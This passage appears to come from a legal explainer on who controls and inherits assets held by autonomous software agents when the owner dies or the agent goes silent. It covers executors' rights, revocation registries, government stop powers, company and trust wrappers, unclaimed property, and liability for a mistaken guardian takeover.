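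A death does not undo completed acts either. In *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004), the Michigan Supreme Court held that once an agent has completed all the necessary actions, a third party must follow the instruction even if the principal then dies. By the same reasoning, an exchange might have to carry out a sale that a guardian had fully arranged the day before the owner died. It is uncertain whether a signed blockchain transaction counts as complete before it reaches the ledger, which the court did not consider.

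Blycha and colleagues explain that a principal who has presented someone as authorised can remain bound to outsiders who have not heard that the authority was revoked. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man's insanity ended his agent's authority, but he still had to honour the agent's dealings with a trader who did not know. US courts call this *apparent authority*. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, it must rest on the principal's own words or actions, and the outsider's reliance must be reasonable.

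An owner who lists a software agent in a public registry and then replaces it might be responsible for deals the old agent makes with customers who still see the listing. The doctrine behind this liability was developed for human agents, so a court might instead reach the same result by treating the software's offers as the owner's own. In either case, the owner should correct the listing and tell regular customers as soon as the handover is complete.

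### What executors may do

Most US law on access to digital assets by executors of wills follows a model act from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt. The act covers virtual currency and also applies to trustees, court-appointed conservators and people with a power of attorney. Not every state has adopted it yet. In its 2025–2026 session, the Massachusetts legislature was considering a bill to do so, *An Act relative to access to a decedent's electronic mail accounts*.

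Under New York law as of July 2024, set out in the New York State Senate's *Fiduciary duty and authority*, an executor who manages digital assets has the same duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality as one who manages physical property. The executor has a right to access digital assets that no company holds and no terms of service cover, such as most assets in a self-managed wallet. An executor who acts within those duties also counts as an authorised user under laws against computer intrusion.

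A legal right of access does not include the passwords or keys needed to use it. The corresponding provision in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) does not require a company to share passwords or decrypt devices. Under *Probate Code section 874*, as published by Public.Law, an executor gets no greater rights than the user had. An executor may also not know that an agent exists. *Beyond the Grave*, a law review article, reports that the average user has about ninety digital accounts and that a will rarely contains useful directions to them, because it becomes a public record.

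New York also forbids an executor from using this authority to impersonate the user. If the guardians send the owner a yearly challenge, an executor who answers it with the dead owner's key may well break this rule, because the answer indicates that the owner is alive. The executor should contact the guardians openly instead.

The guardians' choice of successor can conflict with the will. Suppose the account's code gives control to the owner's business partner, but the will leaves everything to a daughter. The partner could sign transactions moving the assets, but the estate would have the better claim to own them. The owner can avoid this by naming the same person in both places, or by having a lawyer structure the transfer to the partner as a valid gift or trust.

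### Proposals for revoking authority and ordering a stop

Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which a registry would link each AI agent to an identified person or organisation, and a program would check the agent's legal documents before it acts. These documents would list events that end the agent's authority, such as an order from its owner, a breach of contract or unregistered copying. When one occurred, a *revocation instrument* would cancel the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, and businesses in the system would refuse the agent's requests. The system would record separately when the agent's authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped.

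The most useful proposal is that businesses agree by contract that they have notice of a revocation from the moment the system records it. That would shorten the period in which a replaced agent could still bind its owner. But the agreement would not bind outsiders, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that new legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders. People could also still run agents outside the system. The protocol for checking an agent's authority needs a detailed specification, and simulation results are still to come.

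Under this proposal, an orphaned agent would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and participating businesses would then refuse to deal with it. If full termination would cause a large loss, Blycha and colleagues allow the agent's powers to be narrowed instead. An owner could then let the agent keep adding collateral to its loan.

Public authorities have few powers that would help with a handover. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's agencies can require a suspension after a serious incident. The EU requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to suspend them in some circumstances. None of these rules determines who should receive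 an agent's money.

No AI-specific US law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to halt one after certain incidents. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop a system include reasons and conditions for restarting it, and expire after a short period unless an authority renews them. Affected parties could seek a prompt review. The proposals are for governments and cover stopping activity, not moving assets. But Perez notes that authority to stop a system can also come from a contract, so guardians could adopt the same safeguards. Their control might lapse after 72 hours unless they recorded new reasons for keeping it. That would have returned the account to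 the owner in the example, but only a separate limit on sales would have prevented the loss.

### Companies, trusts and registered DAOs

A *legal wrapper* is an organisation or arrangement that holds title to the assets and sets out who may act on its behalf. Its main advantage is that it can outlast the person who created it. The table gives the usual legal position, though details vary by country and state.

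| Arrangement | Who has title | What gives the successor authority | If the founder dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | The founder | An agreement or power of attorney | The authority generally ends, and the assets pass to the estate |
| Company | The company | A decision by its directors or its governing documents | The company continues, and the founder's shares pass to the estate |
| Trust | The trustee, for named beneficiaries | The trust document, which can name a replacement trustee | The trust can continue |
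| Registered DAO | The organisation | Its governing documents and votes | The organisation continues if enough members take part |

For the example agent, a company with two directors would be a simple choice. If one died, the other could show an exchange or a court a document proving their authority to act. A company whose only director has died may be unable to act until the heirs or a court appoint another. A trust gives beneficiaries clearer protection, because the trustee must manage the assets for them.

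A DAO without a legal form can expose its members to claims. Federal courts in California let lawsuits against bZx DAO in 2023 and Lido DAO in 2024 proceed on the theory that each DAO was a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that lets a DAO register as a limited liability company, which can own property and sue in its own name.

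A wrapper works only if the owner transfers title to it and keeps its documents consistent with the account's code. Suppose the company's rules give its directors the power to appoint a successor, but the smart contract gives that power to three guardians. The guardians could then install someone the company does not recognise. That person would control assets to which the company holds title, which is the problem the wrapper was meant to prevent.

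### When no owner comes forward

An owner still has title to assets after losing the key or after the agent that controls them stops responding. The law generally treats property as abandoned only if the owner meant to give it up, so a stranger who finds a way into the agent's account has no right to keep the money.

US states also have *unclaimed property* laws, which generally require a business holding someone's property to turn it over to the state after a long period without contact. The owner can claim it later. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, describes a Utah bill that would presume digital assets abandoned after three years and provide for a custodian to hold them for the state. The bill had reached its second chamber by 19 February 2026.

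Unclaimed-property laws suit a company like Coinbase, which can identify inactive customers and transfer their assets. They are harder to apply to a smart-contract account, because there may be no business for the state to contact. It is unclear whether guardians who can replace the account's signer would count as holders under these laws. If nobody can sign, a state may have a legal claim to the assets but no way to collect them.

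Property with no surviving owner usually goes to the state, not to a community body like the one in Hu and Fangting's fictional standard. In England, the Crown generally receives the assets of people who die without a will or close enough relatives, and those of dissolved companies. This creates a risk for an owner who uses a company to hold the agent's assets. If the only director dies and nobody files the company's annual documents, the registrar can remove it from the register, and the agent might then be trading with money that belongs to the Crown.

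### Who pays for a mistaken handover

No court appears to have ruled on a handover from a failed or wrongly suspected software agent. Perez finds that US law has not settled who is responsible when someone wrongly stops an AI system. Blycha and colleagues report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, left open how contracts would interact with the ordinary law of negligence and agency when harm involves several AI agents. A court would therefore have to apply general rules to the example.

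The takeover may have been lawful even though the agent was healthy. If the owner agreed that guardians could act once the agent had been silent for a set period, they had permission when that period ended. Their position would be weaker if the agreement required an actual failure, or if they knew about the outage and ignored it. Permission to take control may not include permission to sell the assets.

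The size of the loss is arguable. The guardians paid $2,300 too much for the ether. The owner could claim $6,900 because repaying the loan a day later would have cost $41,400 instead of $48,300. The guardians could reply that nobody knew the price would fall. If it had risen by 4.3%, outsiders could have closed the loan and taken $50,400 of the security, so the sale would have saved $2,100.

The owner's best argument is that the guardians could have taken the safer option of adding $10,000 of the free stablecoins to the loan's security. This would have protected the loan at almost no cost and left the decision to sell until the owner returned. If the guardians owed a duty of care, ignoring that option would be good evidence that they broke it. The two guardians who did not approve the takeover would probably have a stronger defence than the three who did.

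A written agreement could settle most of these questions in advance. It could let guardians take over after the agent has been silent for a set period, even if the agent turns out to have been working. It could also forbid them from selling assets in the first few days except to prevent a larger loss, and protect them from claims over honest mistakes but not over carelessness or theft. The owner would then have to bear the cost of an honest mistake or insure against it.
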